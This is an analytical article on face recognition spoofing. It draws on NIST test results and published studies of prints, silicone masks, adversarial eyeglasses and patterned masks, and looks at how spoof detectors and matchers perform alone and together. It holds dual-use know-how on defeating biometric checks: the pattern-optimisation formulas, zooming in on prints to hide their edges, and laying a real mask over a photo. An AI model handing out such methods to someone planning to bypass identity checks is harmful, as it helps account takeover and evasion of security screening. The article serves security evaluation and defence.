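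NIST planned to keep all nine attack types secret because real attackers do not announce their methods. After seeing the results, it named only the types that several developers could detect, so the public doesn't know what the hardest attacks were. The named types were photographs on paper or a tablet, flexible silicone masks that cover the whole head, and protective masks.

The table gives attack miss rates with false alarms held at 1%. "Best" is the algorithm with the lowest miss rate on that row, so it changes from row to row. "Four combined" adds up the scores of four good algorithms.

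| Instrument | Impersonation: best | Impersonation: four combined | Evasion: best | Evasion: four combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silicone imitation mask | 0% | 0% | 5% | 1% |
| Print or tablet, edges visible | 0% | 0% | 0.9% | 0.1% |
| Print or tablet, zoomed in | 0.5% | 0% | 6% | 15% |
| Protective mask | not tested | not tested | 0% | 0% |
| Undisclosed type 1 | 7% | 0.4% | 13% | 6.2% |
| Undisclosed type 2 | not tested | not tested | 12% | 1% |
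| Undisclosed type 4 | 13% | 10% | 62% | 26% |
| Undisclosed type 5 | not tested | not tested | 0% | 4% |
| Undisclosed type 7 | 1.2% | 0.6% | 14% | 1.7% |
| Undisclosed type 9 | not tested | not tested | 5.2% | 0.3% |

Optimists can point to the impersonation results, in which the best software detected every silicone imitation mask and every ordinary print without a depth sensor or an infrared lamp. Biometric Update's *Biometric presentation attack detection shows maturity in NIST evaluation* concluded that businesses using the best software could be confident of catching most spoof attempts, at least on laboratory evidence.

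But a bank has to buy a particular detector, and no single detector matched the lowest miss rates across all the attack types. CyberLink's best entry missed 13% of type 4, the lowest rate for that type, but 60% of zoomed-in prints. ID R&D's best entry missed 0.5% of zoomed-in prints and 42% of type 4. In NIST's announcement of the results, Mei Ngan said that some developers' algorithms could detect two or three types of attack but "none caught them all". Most products were also far behind the leaders. The median algorithm missed about 40% of prints with visible edges and 90% of type 1.

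A bank might prefer to hold misses at 1% and accept more false alarms. At that setting, the best algorithm against type 4 attacks would have flagged 20% of genuine presentations. The best against type 1, an iProov entry, would have flagged 6.9%. NIST also lists that entry as missing every type 1 attack when false alarms are held at 1%. The software returned no answer for 1.6% of genuine pictures, and NIST counts a missing answer as a detected attack, so the software's false alarm rate could not fall to 1%.

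The 62% miss rate for type 4 in the evasion task may partly reflect how little work developers had put into detecting evasion. Both tasks used the same 619 pictures of this type. CyberLink's software missed 13% of them in the impersonation task and 63% in the evasion task, so it was able to detect this kind of attack. Ngan and colleagues take such differences as evidence that developers aimed impersonation detection and evasion detection at different attacks.

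### Zooming in on a print

In the ordinary prints, the edge of the paper or tablet and the hands of the person holding it were usually visible. Ngan and colleagues repeated the test with the pictures zoomed in so that only the face remained. An entry from Alice Biometrics that had missed no ordinary prints now missed 22%, and the miss rate of CyberLink's best entry rose from 1.6% to 60%. These detectors probably relied on edges and fingers more than on the printed face. A thief can remove those cues by holding the print closer to the camera.

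Ngan and colleagues write that zooming in raised error rates for all algorithms, but their full results contain exceptions. At a 1% false alarm rate, the error rate fell from 45% to 27% for one Veridas entry and from 37% to 19% for one from PXL Vision. The median barely changed, at about 41%. Zooming in mainly hurt some of the detectors that had looked excellent, while ID R&D's best entry showed that software can detect spoofs without seeing the edges.

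### Combining detectors

Ngan and colleagues combined detectors by adding their scores, which run from −1 for a genuine presentation to +1 for an attack. Suppose four detectors score a printed photo −0.3, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, for a total of 2.0, and score a genuine customer 0.7, −0.9, −0.8 and −0.9, for a total of −1.9. A threshold of zero classifies both correctly, even though one detector is wrong each time. The method works when the detectors make their mistakes on different pictures.

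In the impersonation task, the combination did at least as well as the best single algorithm on every instrument, and it cut the miss rate for type 1 from 7% to 0.4%. This is good evidence that engineering can contain spoofing, because the combination used only existing algorithms. But NIST chose the four from algorithms that had already done well on the same pictures, which probably makes the result look better than it is. The combination is also slow, and would take about 11 seconds per picture if the four algorithms ran one after another on NIST's server.

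Adding scores can make detection worse when some of the detectors are poor. In the evasion task, the combination of four algorithms missed 15% of zoomed-in prints, while the best single algorithm missed 6%. One of the four, CyberLink's, missed 90% of these pictures by itself, so its scores diluted those of the better detectors.

Some algorithms detected spoofs better from video than from stills. With missed attacks held at 1%, one HyperVerge entry flagged every genuine presentation as an attack when given stills, but only 7% when given videos. Other algorithms did slightly worse with video. The impersonation comparison used only 79 attack videos, so a couple of clips can account for a difference of two or three percentage points.

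### Protective masks as "evasion"

Rank One's two entries flagged every protective mask in the evasion task, and another four of the 27 algorithms missed less than 2%. Eighteen missed more than half. Surgical masks are easy to see, so such a wide split suggests that the developers had different ideas about what to flag.

The near-perfect scores did not carry over to other kinds of evasion. Rank One's entries missed 99.6% of the prints in the same task and about 75% of the silicone imitation masks. One of Onfido's entries missed only 5% of the silicone imitation masks but 90% of the protective ones. Rank One's software had evidently learned to recognise a covering over the nose and mouth, and NIST counted that as detecting an attack, whatever the wearer's reason for the mask.

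This makes a perfect score less useful to a casino than it sounds. Imagine 10,000 visitors, of whom 300 wear protective masks for their health and one, a banned player, wears one to avoid being recognised. The detector flags all 301 and, at a false alarm rate of 1%, about 97 barefaced visitors. The guards now have 398 people to stop and no help from the detector in picking out the banned player. The casino would do better to send the 301 masked faces to a matcher trained during the pandemic to recognise such faces. If the detector rejects masked faces before they reach the matcher, the casino gets no benefit from that training.

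### Beyond the 2023 test

Ngan and colleagues ran the software on stored pictures of cooperative people who sat roughly in the middle of the frame with neutral expressions. They left out depth sensors, infrared cameras, challenge-response and injection attacks, so much of the engineering that optimists rely on was untested. A depth sensor would presumably have caught many of the zoomed-in prints, but NIST's figures don't measure how much better a phone with one would do against the undisclosed attacks.

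NIST does not appear to have published a second round. Its web page *Face Technology Evaluations* (2016), last updated in April 2025, gives a schedule for repeat submissions to several tests of matching and image analysis, but not for spoof detection.

Newer results come mostly from vendors. Biometric Update's *Oz Forensics passes Level 3 biometric PAD evaluation by BixeLab* reports no errors in 100 attacks. Biometric Update's *Mitek’s passive liveness impresses in biometric image benchmark* relays Mitek's claims that it missed no attacks in a US government assessment and took the top three places in a 2026 competition with undisclosed attack pictures. Mitek has not published its error rates from the competition.

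## The case that attackers will adapt to both

Oz Forensics' spoof detector stopped all 100 attacks in its laboratory test. A thief who hears of this result has no reason to try any of those attacks. He can install an app that uses the same software, test other attacks on his own phone, and approach a customer's account only when he has found one that works. Sceptics think attackers will defeat both better matchers and better spoof detectors this way, because developers have to choose their defence before the attacker chooses his method.

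There is no obvious limit to the instruments an attacker could use. *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) covers 40 papers from 2016 to 2024, in which attackers wore patterned hats, glasses, stickers and make-up, used infrared light and lasers, or projected images onto their own faces. More recently, *From Pixels to Reality* (2026) puts the pattern on a phone screen, and *Ghost Attack* (2026) uses Pepper's ghost, a stage illusion, to place a reflection between the camera and the face. Developers have to anticipate every instrument, because an attacker needs only one that they missed.

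Faces also make poor secrets because they can't be replaced. If a thief learns a customer's password, the bank can have the customer choose another, which makes the stolen one worthless. If the bank deletes the customer's face template and enrols him again, the new template will describe the same face, and the thief's photograph will match it as well as before. Kilany and Mahfouz (2025), in *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks*, note that face images are much easier to collect online than fingerprints or irises, which require special sensors. They mention this as a help to developers who need training pictures, but it helps thieves too. Sceptics argue that if the bank relies on a spoof detector instead of secrecy, its security depends entirely on that detector.

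An attacker may also get several tries. Temoshok and colleagues recommend a ceiling of 7% on the attack match rate. At that rate, a thief who made ten independent attempts would have about a 52% chance (1 − 0.93^10) of getting in at least once. Attempts with the same print are not independent, since a detector that rejects it once will probably reject it again, but the thief can change the print, the lighting or the angle after each failure.

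A banned casino player has a harder time learning which disguises work. The camera doesn't show him when it has failed to match him, and he finds out that a disguise has failed only when a guard stops him.

### Computing a pattern

A photograph or an imitation mask copies a face. In a physical adversarial attack, the attacker instead picks a region he can cover, such as the frame of his glasses, and a computer searches for the colours that change the matcher's score the most. If *x* is a picture of the attacker and *p* is the pattern, the altered picture is

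*x*′ = (1 − *M*) · *x* + *M* · *p*

where *M* is 1 for pixels inside the region and 0 everywhere else. The matcher *f* turns *x*′ into a vector. Let *u* be the attacker's own template, *v* the template of the person he wants to impersonate, and *s* the cosine score. His two possible aims are:

- Evasion: choose *p* to minimise the average of *s*(*f*(*x*′), *u*).
- Impersonation: choose *p* to maximise the average of *s*(*f*(*x*′), *v*).

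The average covers many versions of the picture, with different head positions, lighting and placements of the object. Suppose the threshold is 0.38. One pattern lowers a banned player's score to 0.10 in dim light but only to 0.70 in bright light, for an average of 0.40. Another lowers it to 0.35 in both. The search selects the second pattern because its average is lower, and that pattern hides him in either light.

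The attacker computes the pattern with much the same mathematics that developers use to train a matcher, but he changes the picture and keeps the network fixed. Doing this directly requires access to the target network's internals and is called a white-box attack. In a black-box attack, he lacks that access, so he either computes the pattern on a different matcher and hopes it also works on the target, or submits pictures to the target and uses the results to adjust the pattern.

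*Accessorize to a Crime* (Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2016) mentions one explanation for why small changes can have large effects. Each unit in a neural network adds up many inputs, so slight changes accumulate if they all push the total the same way. Suppose a unit adds 1,000 pixel values, each with a weight of +1 or −1. Changing every pixel by 0.01 in the direction that raises the total shifts it by 10. Changing each by 0.01 in a random direction typically shifts it by only about 0.3, because most of the changes cancel out. A computed pattern can therefore affect the network's output far more than a merely colourful one.

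### The eyeglass frames of 2016

Sharif and colleagues tested this idea with printed eyeglass frames that covered about 6% of the face image. Three of the researchers wore them. The team adapted an existing network to recognise 10 people in one version and 143 in another, including the three wearers. These networks assigned each image to the most probable person among those they were trained to recognise, unlike a bank's matcher. Evasion succeeded if the network chose anyone other than the wearer.

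The team took 30 to 50 pictures of each wearer for each test. The last column of the table counts an impersonation only if the network's confidence also exceeded a threshold of 0.85 for the smaller network or 0.90 for the larger one.

| Wearer | People known to the network | Evasion | Person impersonated | Impersonation | Impersonation with threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man, 41 | 10 | 100% | Milla Jovovich | 87.9% | 48.5% |
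| Woman, 24 | 10 | 97.2% | A male co-author | 88.0% | 75.0% |
| Man, 24 | 10 | 80.0% | Clive Owen | 16.1% | 0% |
| Man, 41 | 143 | 100% | John Malkovich | 100% | 100% |
| Woman, 24 | 143 | 100% | Colin Powell | 16.2% | 0% |
| Man, 24 | 143 | 100% | Carson Daly | 100% | 100% |

At its threshold of 0.85, the smaller network had a false match rate of zero on the team's test pictures, but it still accepted the woman as her male colleague in three quarters of her attempts. These results are for the matcher alone, with no spoof detector.

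None of the younger man's pictures evaded the smaller network with the ordinary frames, so he needed larger ones that covered 10% of the picture. Sharif and colleagues suspect that the network had learned to associate glasses with him, because he was the only wearer with glasses on in the training pictures.

The conditions favoured the attackers. They knew the network's internals, stood at a fixed distance with neutral expressions, and posed in a room without outside windows. Wang and colleagues also report that later research found the frames ineffective against more advanced matchers. By then the original team had improved its method, and *Adversarial Generative Nets* (Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2018) describes new frames for both evasion and impersonation. The 2016 percentages therefore provide little evidence of how often either set of frames would work today.

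### The patterned masks of 2021

Glasses leave most of the face uncovered, but they sit next to the eyes, which matchers rely on heavily. A protective mask covers the nose and mouth, which developers trained matchers to work without during the pandemic. If a pattern on a mask can still prevent a matcher from recognizing the wearer, then good performance on ordinary masks is weaker evidence of resistance to attackers than it seems.

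In *Adversarial Mask*, Zolfi, Avidan and colleagues (2021) used 500 pictures of 100 people from a public collection to compute a single mask pattern meant to stop a face matcher from recognising anyone who wore it. They tested it on 15 men and 15 women, who each walked down a long corridor in front of a security camera, once with a bare face and once with each of six masks. The table covers only the video frames in which the software found a face, and gives the share of those in which the matcher recognised the volunteer.

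| Covering | Frames recognised |
|---|---|
| None | 74.8% |
| Mask with random colours | 54.8% |
| Ordinary blue mask | 53.0% |
| Mask showing a man's lower face | 30.9% |
| Mask showing a woman's lower face | 28.4% |
| Computed pattern on fabric | 5.7% |
| Computed pattern on paper | 4.6% |

Random colours had about the same effect as plain blue, so bright printing alone does not explain the result. The system identified a person only after recognising them in at least 7 of 10 consecutive frames. It missed 29 of the 30 people wearing the fabric mask with the computed pattern, but no more than five in any mask without one.

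This weakens the hope that a disguise will fail in one of the many frames a casino camera records. The casino could raise an alert after a single match. If frames were independent, a player whom the matcher recognised 5.7% of the time would have about a 95% chance of triggering at least one alert in 50 frames. But Zolfi and colleagues set the threshold to accept 1% of strangers, so an innocent visitor would have about a 39% chance of triggering an alert against just one watchlist entry. A stricter threshold would reduce false alerts but make the patterned mask even more effective.

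The main reason for caution is that Zolfi and colleagues used a research network not designed for masked faces, although they did add digitally masked pictures to each volunteer's stored reference. They also computed the pattern for that same network. A matcher trained during the pandemic might resist the pattern better because it gives less weight to the lower face. The matcher in the earlier example scores the two halves of the face separately and accepts totals of at least 0.6. If the upper half scores 0.8 and a pattern drives the lower half down to −1, the total is −0.1 with equal weights. With 90% of the weight on the upper half, the total is 0.62, and the matcher still recognises the wearer. Real networks don't divide a face so neatly, and the corridor experiment did not include one trained on masked faces.

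### What defenders have tried

Zolfi and colleagues also tested a defence in which software draws an ordinary blue mask over whatever mask the person is wearing. This raised the recognition rate on the corridor videos from 5.7% to 57.3%, slightly above the rate for real blue masks. Because the drawn mask covers anything printed on the real one, the defence should work against patterns the developer has never seen. This is the study's best evidence against the sceptics, though a banned player could respond by covering his eyes as well.

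However, the software has to detect a mask before it can draw over it. In *Masked Faces with Faced Masks*, Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2022) attacked a matcher and a mask detector together by simulating masks printed with the lower half of another face. The matcher searched for 3,530 pictures of 80 celebrities in a collection of a million images. With only the printed face on the masks, the matcher identified about 51% of the pictures correctly, and the detector found about 28% of the masks. After the team added a computed texture, the matcher identified almost none of the pictures, and the detector found about 7% of the masks. The same attack could work against a casino that sends masked visitors to a special matcher, since its system would treat them as barefaced. But all the masks were digital, and printing them might spoil the texture.

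The survey by Kilany and Mahfouz covers a wider range of attacks, most of which change the pixels of a digital picture by amounts too small to see. One of them, AdvFaces, needs only one picture of the person and evaded recognition in 97.22% of attempts. Such results provide little evidence about attacks by someone standing in front of a camera. In a digital test by Sharif and colleagues, the attack changed each face pixel by an average of 1.7 units, while printing and scanning a pattern introduced an average error of 22.9. An attacker could use changes that small only by bypassing the camera and feeding the picture directly into the system.

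Kilany and Mahfouz divide the defences into those that retrain the matcher and those that process the picture first. The main retraining method is adversarial training, which Wang and colleagues write as a contest between two searches:

min over *θ* of the max over *p* of *L*(*θ*, *p*)

Here *θ* stands for the matcher's internal settings and *L* for its error. The inner search finds the pattern that increases the error most, and the outer search adjusts the settings to reduce that error. After many rounds, the matcher should work even against the worst pattern the developer can find. But the inner search covers only the instruments the developer has thought of, so training against patterned glasses may not help against a projector. Kilany and Mahfouz report that this kind of training protects against particular attacks but leaves the matcher open to others. It also takes longer than ordinary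 training and often makes the matcher less accurate on unaltered pictures.

Other defences compress, crop or smooth the picture to destroy the pattern before it reaches the matcher. Some systems use a detector and clean only the pictures it flags, which avoids altering those of honest customers. Kilany and Mahfouz warn that attackers can bypass many such detectors, and that many of the successful detectors worked only with a small, fixed group of people. These experiments mostly used invisible digital changes, so they are weak evidence about patterns that a person can print and wear.

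A spoof detector that checks for a pulse, real skin and a three-dimensional face should accept someone in patterned glasses, because he is a live person. Kilany and Mahfouz describe a method, ProjAttacker, that gets around such checks by projecting changing patterns onto a live face. *Ghost Attack* claims that its method fools the matcher, the spoof detector and software that looks for morphs (blends of two people's faces) at the same time. It reports a high success rate against five open-source matchers, but that does not show that the method would defeat a bank's complete system.

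### Unknown matchers, bystanders and limited attempts

Optimists reply that real attackers rarely know which matcher they are attacking. Wang and colleagues agree that attacks are still difficult to transfer to confidential commercial systems. *FACESEC* (2021), an evaluation of five face recognition systems, found that knowing the network's architecture helps a black-box attacker much more than knowing its training data. A bank may therefore gain some protection by keeping its system's architecture private.

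How much an operator gains by keeping its matcher secret depends on how different that matcher is from the ones attackers can download. The pattern that Zolfi and colleagues computed on a 100-layer network reduced the average similarity score to 0.17 on a 50-layer version and 0.28 on an 18-layer version, both below the 0.38 threshold used in their corridor test. Those networks were closely related to the original. Commercial matchers may differ more, though Zhu and colleagues report that nearly all entrants in the 2021 masked-face competition trained with variants of the same loss, ArcFace.

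Recent work has made secrecy about the matcher a less convincing defence against evasion. *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems* (2025) presents printed patches for evasion that do not require access to the target matcher. *From Pixels to Reality* observes that earlier evaluations rarely included closed commercial cameras, and reports that its phone-screen patterns evaded commercial services and a real camera better than previous attacks did. Impersonating a chosen person on an unknown system is harder, because the pattern has to produce a match with that person rather than just prevent a match.

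Another reply is that people will notice the pattern. Sharif and colleagues concede that only a study with human observers could settle this, and they did not run one. Zolfi and colleagues argued that their mask would not arouse suspicion because so many people wore masks during the pandemic, but that argument weakens as fewer people wear them. A casino guard may well stop someone whose mask has half a strange face printed on it, but nobody is there to notice when a thief unlocks a stolen phone at home.

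Limits on attempts help most when an attack works only occasionally. The 24-year-old man in the eyeglass study passed as Clive Owen in 16.1% of his pictures. If each picture were an independent attempt, five tries would give him a 58% chance of success, while a system that locked after one failed try would limit him to 16%. The threshold was more effective, reducing his success rate to zero however often he tried.

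But limiting logins doesn't stop attackers from practicing elsewhere. Sharif and colleagues also attacked Face++, a commercial service, by submitting digitally altered pictures and reading its confidence scores. All four impersonations succeeded, after an average of 25 to 134 queries each, and the service allowed 50,000 free queries a month. The researchers concluded that limiting queries will not always stop an attack. A bank can make practice harder by returning only "yes" or "no" and locking the account after a few failures, but it can't control what a thief does with a similar matcher on his own computer.

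### A face as one factor among several

The sceptics conclude that a bank should assume someone will eventually get past its face recognition, and should require something else as well. NIST takes a similar approach in the current revision of its Digital Identity Guidelines, SP 800-63-4. The part on logins (Temoshok et al., July 2025) requires a physical authenticator alongside face recognition, even when the login has a spoof detector.

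The detector may not be enough, even if it passes the ISO/IEC 30107 testing that the draft required. Bringer (2024), in *Brief comments on 63B-4*, objected that such tests fail to catch weaknesses in the best products, and recommended security evaluations in which the examiner actively looks for them. An examiner who can change methods after each failure is more like the attacker the sceptics have in mind.

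If a login requires a physical authenticator, an attacker must obtain that device as well as spoof the face. Suppose a spoof works half the time. A criminal with photographs of 10,000 customers could break into about 5,000 accounts if a face were enough, but into none if each login also required the customer's own phone. A thief who has stolen one of those phones still gets in half the time if the face is the only other check, so the bank may want a PIN for large transfers.

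The casino can't use this solution at its door. A bank customer produces a second factor because he wants to be recognised, while a banned player is trying to avoid recognition. The casino could demand an identity document from every visitor, but it would then rely more on the document than on the camera.

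## Does a more accurate matcher resist spoofing better?

Whether a more accurate matcher resists spoofing better seems to depend on how much of the attacker's own face the spoof leaves visible. A printed photo of the target leaves none of it visible, and accurate matchers accept nearly every one. Silicone imitation masks and make-up copy the target's face less exactly, so a better matcher may help against those.

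### Why greater accuracy need not lower a spoof's score

A printed photo of the customer differs from his enrolled photograph in sharpness, colour and texture, but a cheap camera in a dim room causes many of the same differences. A matcher trained to tolerate these differences in genuine customers will therefore tend to tolerate them in a print too.

A simple model shows the effect. Let *v* be the customer's template, with a length of 1, and suppose that printing his picture adds a component of length *k* at right angles to *v*. The cosine score of the print is then

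*s* = 1 / √(1 + *k*²)

If *k* = 1, the print scores 0.71, and a matcher with a threshold of 0.75 rejects it. If further training halves *k*, the print scores 0.89 and the matcher accepts it. The formula doesn't include strangers' scores, so a developer could greatly lower those scores, and so the false match rate, without changing the print's score.

Better accuracy can still help indirectly. If genuine customers now score 0.97, the bank can raise its threshold to 0.90 and reject the print without locking those customers out. But this works only if the print scores noticeably lower than the customers do.

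Kang, Chen and colleagues (*OODFace*, 2024) measured how accurate 19 matchers are on poor-quality images. On clean pairs, SphereFace, a matcher from 2017, was right 98.2% of the time and ArcFace, from 2019, 99.5%. With random noise added, SphereFace fell to 73.1% and ArcFace only to 93.2%. A matcher that recognises a face through noise will probably also recognise it in a printed photograph, although this experiment did not include prints.

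Accuracy on clean pictures poorly predicted how well a matcher tolerated damaged ones. TopoFR, a matcher from 2024, was right on 99.8% of clean pairs but averaged 92.5% across the 20 kinds of damage, less than ArcFace's 95.2%. So a bank can't tell from a high accuracy figure how a matcher will handle a blurred print.

### Prints, silicone and make-up

An earlier European project, TABULA RASA, had found that more accurate face recognition systems tended to accept more spoofs. *Deeply Vulnerable* (Mohammadi, Bhattacharjee and Marcel, 2017) followed this up with prints and replays from three public collections. It tested three neural networks, an older method with hand-designed features and a commercial product from Rank One, all without a spoof detector. The neural networks' attack match rates were consistently above 90% and often above 98%.

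In *Spoofing Deep Face Recognition with Custom Silicone Masks* (2018), the same researchers, Bhattacharjee, Mohammadi and Marcel, tested the three networks on a harder kind of attack. A special-effects company made silicone masks of six people from 3D scans, photographs and measurements, at about $4,000 per mask. The table compares the results with those for prints and screens. All the figures are for the matcher alone.

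| Matcher | False match rate, print and screen test | Prints and screens accepted | False match rate, silicone test | Silicone masks accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceNet | 0.1% | 99.9% | 0% | 22.6% |
| LightCNN | 1.0% | 99.8% | 3.0% | 42.1% |
| VGG-Face | 0.3% | 97.0% | 4.2% | 57.9% |

FaceNet made the fewest errors on honest users in both tests. It accepted the most prints and screens but the fewest silicone masks. The silicone result is the best evidence here that accuracy can help against spoofs. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the silicone masks were less realistic than the prints. That would fit the model, because a sculptor's small mistakes change the shape of the face, and a good matcher has learned to detect differences in shape.

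However, the comparison is biased in FaceNet's favor. The researchers chose each threshold after the test, at the point that best separated genuine users from strangers, and at those thresholds FaceNet accepted no strangers while VGG-Face accepted 4.2%. A stricter threshold would have made VGG-Face reject more silicone masks and more genuine users. Six masks are also a very small sample, even though the team filmed them 160 times under four kinds of lighting.

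Even FaceNet accepted more than one in five silicone masks while rejecting every stranger. Kang and colleagues later made imitation masks from five materials and found that poor picture quality affected the masks differently from real faces, and that the difference depended on the material. They think spoof detectors might be able to use this difference.

Make-up leaves the attacker's own bone structure in the picture. In *Detection of Makeup Presentation Attacks based on Deep Face Representations* (2020), genuine users had an average score of 0.945, strangers 0.057 and people made up to look like the target 0.168. The attackers therefore looked much more like strangers than like the target, and a stricter threshold stopped most of them:

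| False match rate | False non-match rate | Attack match rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.03% | 17.1% |
| 0.1% | 0.03% | 6.3% |
| 0.01% | 0.08% | 2.1% |
| 0.001% | 6.3% | 0% |

At a false match rate of one in 10,000, the limit NIST sets for logins, the matcher alone stopped about 98% of the make-up attacks and rejected fewer than one genuine user in 1,000. A less accurate matcher would have rejected many more genuine users at that false match rate. A bank gains little from moving to the strictest setting in the table, which would turn away one genuine user in 16 to stop the last 2% of attacks.

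### Spoofs with protective masks

The pandemic gave attackers another option, because a bank that accepts customers in protective masks has to accept faces with only the upper half showing. *Real Masks and Spoof Faces* (Fang, Damer and colleagues, 2021) tested how this affects matchers and spoof detectors. The study started with videos that 47 people had recorded at home, looking into a camera as if logging in. Each person made nine videos over three days, three with a bare face and six in a protective mask.

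The team printed a frame from each video and also played the videos on tablets. They filmed the prints and screens with three tablets, from full view to a close-up of the face. The resulting collection, the Collaborative Real Mask Attack database (CRMA), has 12,690 attack videos of three kinds:

- An unmasked spoof is a print or replay of a bare face.
- A masked spoof is a print or replay of someone wearing a protective mask.
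- A covered spoof is a print or replay of a bare face with a real protective mask laid over the nose and mouth.

A covered spoof is easy to make, since the thief needs only an ordinary photograph of the customer and a medical mask.

Fang and colleagues ran three matchers without a spoof detector. Each matcher compared the probe videos with a first-day recording of the person. The team set the threshold to give a 1% false match rate on either bare-faced or masked probes. The table gives the results for bare-faced references. Genuine users are bare-faced in the "bare" rows and masked in the "masked" rows.

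| Matcher | Probes used to set the threshold | Genuine users accepted | Unmasked spoofs accepted | Masked spoofs accepted | Covered spoofs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace | Bare | 100% | 98.40% | 81.61% | 97.10% |
| ArcFace | Masked | 96.56% | 98.73% | 88.57% | 98.56% |
| VGGFace2 | Bare | 100% | 99.47% | 71.54% | 97.23% |
| VGGFace2 | Masked | 94.2% | 99.86% | 90.24% | 99.55% |
| SphereFace | Bare | 75.85% | 66.31% | 2.80% | 10.45% |
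| SphereFace | Masked | 19.99% | 84.17% | 15.26% | 40.00% |

With the threshold set for masked users, ArcFace accepted about 99% of covered spoofs and about 97% of real users wearing masks. The design of the test may explain the difference. The team made spoofs from all nine videos, including the first-day recordings that served as references, and the article does not mention excluding those spoofs from the test. Some spoofs may therefore have been copies of the reference, which few attackers would have. Even if that explains the difference, ArcFace offered almost no protection against covered spoofs at this threshold.

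SphereFace stopped more attacks mainly because it failed to recognise people. With the threshold set on bare faces, it accepted only about one covered spoof in ten, but it also rejected a quarter of the bare-faced users. With the threshold set for masked users, it rejected four out of five of them and accepted covered spoofs twice as often as it accepted genuine users.

Resetting the threshold for masked users made all three matchers accept more spoofs of every kind. The spoofs and the references were the same in both rows, so the threshold must have dropped. It probably dropped because strangers in masks score lower against bare-faced references, so a lower threshold gives the same 1% false match rate. In NIST's earlier tests, false match rates also usually fell when only one picture had a mask.

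A bank could limit the damage by using the lower threshold only when it detects a mask. Unmasked spoofs would then have to meet the stricter threshold, but ArcFace accepted 98.40% of them at that threshold. A thief who put a real mask over a spoof would still get the lower threshold.

Enrolling customers in masks doesn't prevent spoofing either. With masked references, ArcFace accepted 70.62% of unmasked spoofs, but 94.20% of masked spoofs and 97.70% of covered ones.

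All of these thresholds are loose, since a false match rate of 1% is 100 times what NIST allows for logins. A stricter setting would stop some of the spoofs, but it would probably not stop many unmasked spoofs without also rejecting genuine users, because ArcFace gave both almost the same range of scores.

### Teaching a spoof detector about masks

If the matcher can't reject prints and replays, the system depends on its spoof detector to do so. Fang and colleagues trained seven detectors only on bare faces, as developers would have done before the pandemic, and set each threshold to give 10% false alarms on a separate group of bare-faced users. The median false alarm rate for people in protective masks was 48.25%.

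The worst of the spoof detectors was Inception, an image network adapted by retraining only its last layer. It flagged 84.21% of masked users as attacks. After the team added masked users, masked spoofs and covered spoofs to the training data, it flagged only 7.02%. But it then missed 54.09% of unmasked replays, up from 27.19%, and 52.17% of masked replays, up from 5.81%.

The extra training may not be the main cause of those misses. The team also reset the threshold, this time to give 10% false alarms among masked and bare-faced users together. If a detector gives masked users suspicious scores, it needs a more lenient threshold to reach that target, which lets more attacks through.

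Serving masked customers doesn't have to make a detector less secure. When the team trained every layer of the same network from scratch, adding masked faces to the training data reduced false alarms on masked users from 48.25% to 18.42% and misses of unmasked replays from 7.50% to 3.90%. These detector results come from only 18 test subjects, so small differences between detectors mean little.

Fang and colleagues also trained all seven detectors on OULU-NPU, a public database from 2017, and tested them on CRMA. The detectors flagged between 68% and 100% of masked users, but also between 40% and 80% of bare-faced ones, so masks were not the only cause of the errors. The new cameras and rooms probably caused much of the failure.

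### The matcher and the detector together

If the detector and the matcher decide independently, multiplying their acceptance rates for customers and for thieves gives the whole system's rates. The following calculation combines the Inception detector with ArcFace, using the threshold for masked users.

Before the detector learned about masks, the system would have accepted this share of masked customers:

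(1 − 0.8421) × 0.9656 = 15.2%

The share of unmasked replays it would have accepted is

0.2719 × 0.9873 = 26.8%

So before training with masked faces, a thief with a video of the customer would have been more likely to get in than the customer wearing a medical mask. After that training, the system accepts 0.9298 × 0.9656 = 89.8% of masked customers and 0.5409 × 0.9873 = 53.4% of unmasked replays. The table also includes covered replays and the version of the detector trained from scratch.

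| Detector, combined with ArcFace | Training data | Masked customers accepted | Unmasked replays accepted | Covered replays accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception, last layer retrained | Bare faces | 15.2% | 26.8% | 0.9% |
| Inception, last layer retrained | Bare and masked faces | 89.8% | 53.4% | 10.1% |
| Inception, trained from scratch | Bare faces | 50.0% | 7.4% | 6.9% |
| Inception, trained from scratch | Bare and masked faces | 78.8% | 3.9% | 2.6% |

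ArcFace does almost nothing to stop the thief in any of these rows. A perfect matcher would never reject a customer or accept a stranger. If it also matched every replay to the customer shown, the system with the first detector would accept 54.1% of unmasked replays, up from 53.4% with ArcFace. Switching to SphereFace would lower the figure to 45.5%, but the system would accept only 18.6% of masked customers. Changing the detector affects how many replays are accepted much more than changing the matcher does.

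The multiplication assumes that ArcFace accepts spoofs the detector misses at the same rate as spoofs in general, which is probably false. A sharp replay without glare is likely to fool both the detector and ArcFace, and both may reject a blurred one, so the true rate for attackers would be somewhat higher than the product. The same applies to customers, since a dark room can impair both the detector and the matcher.

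In this example the error is small. The detector misses 54.09% of replays, so the system can't accept more than that. ArcFace rejects only 1.27% of unmasked spoofs, so even if every one of those had got past the detector, the system would still accept 54.09 − 1.27 = 52.8% of replays. A bigger weakness is that the matcher's rates mix prints with replays, while the detector's cover only replays.

Whether the detector and matcher err independently matters more when the matcher stops a good share of the attacks. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tried a simple silicone-mask detector that uses a thermal camera to flag faces that look too cool. When set so that its two error rates were equal, it missed 7.5% of the masks and flagged 7.5% of real faces. If the errors are independent, multiplying the detector's miss rate by the share of masks each matcher accepts gives an attack match rate of 1.7% with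 FaceNet and 4.3% with VGG-Face, so the more accurate matcher, FaceNet, appears to be worth having.

But with either matcher the true rate could be anywhere from 0% to 7.5%. Silicone warms up when someone wears it for a long time. If the closest-fitting masks also warm up fastest and look most like the target, FaceNet might accept most of the masks the camera misses, and its advantage would disappear.

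### Detectors that concentrate on the eyes

A covered spoof is hard to label because the mask is real cloth, and only the paper or screen around it reveals the attack. *Partial Attack Supervision and Regional Weighted Inference* (Fang, Boutros and colleagues, 2021) presents a detector for this problem that divides the picture into a grid of 14 by 14 patches and scores each one from 0 for an attack to 1 for genuine. In training, the team labelled the real mask on a covered spoof as genuine and the rest of the face as an attack, so that the network did not learn to treat ordinary cloth as a sign of an attack.

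When the detector judges a new picture, it gives patches around the eyes and eyebrows a weight of 0.6, patches on the mask 0.1 and all others 0.3. Suppose a face has only ten patches, with three around the eyes, four on the mask and three elsewhere:

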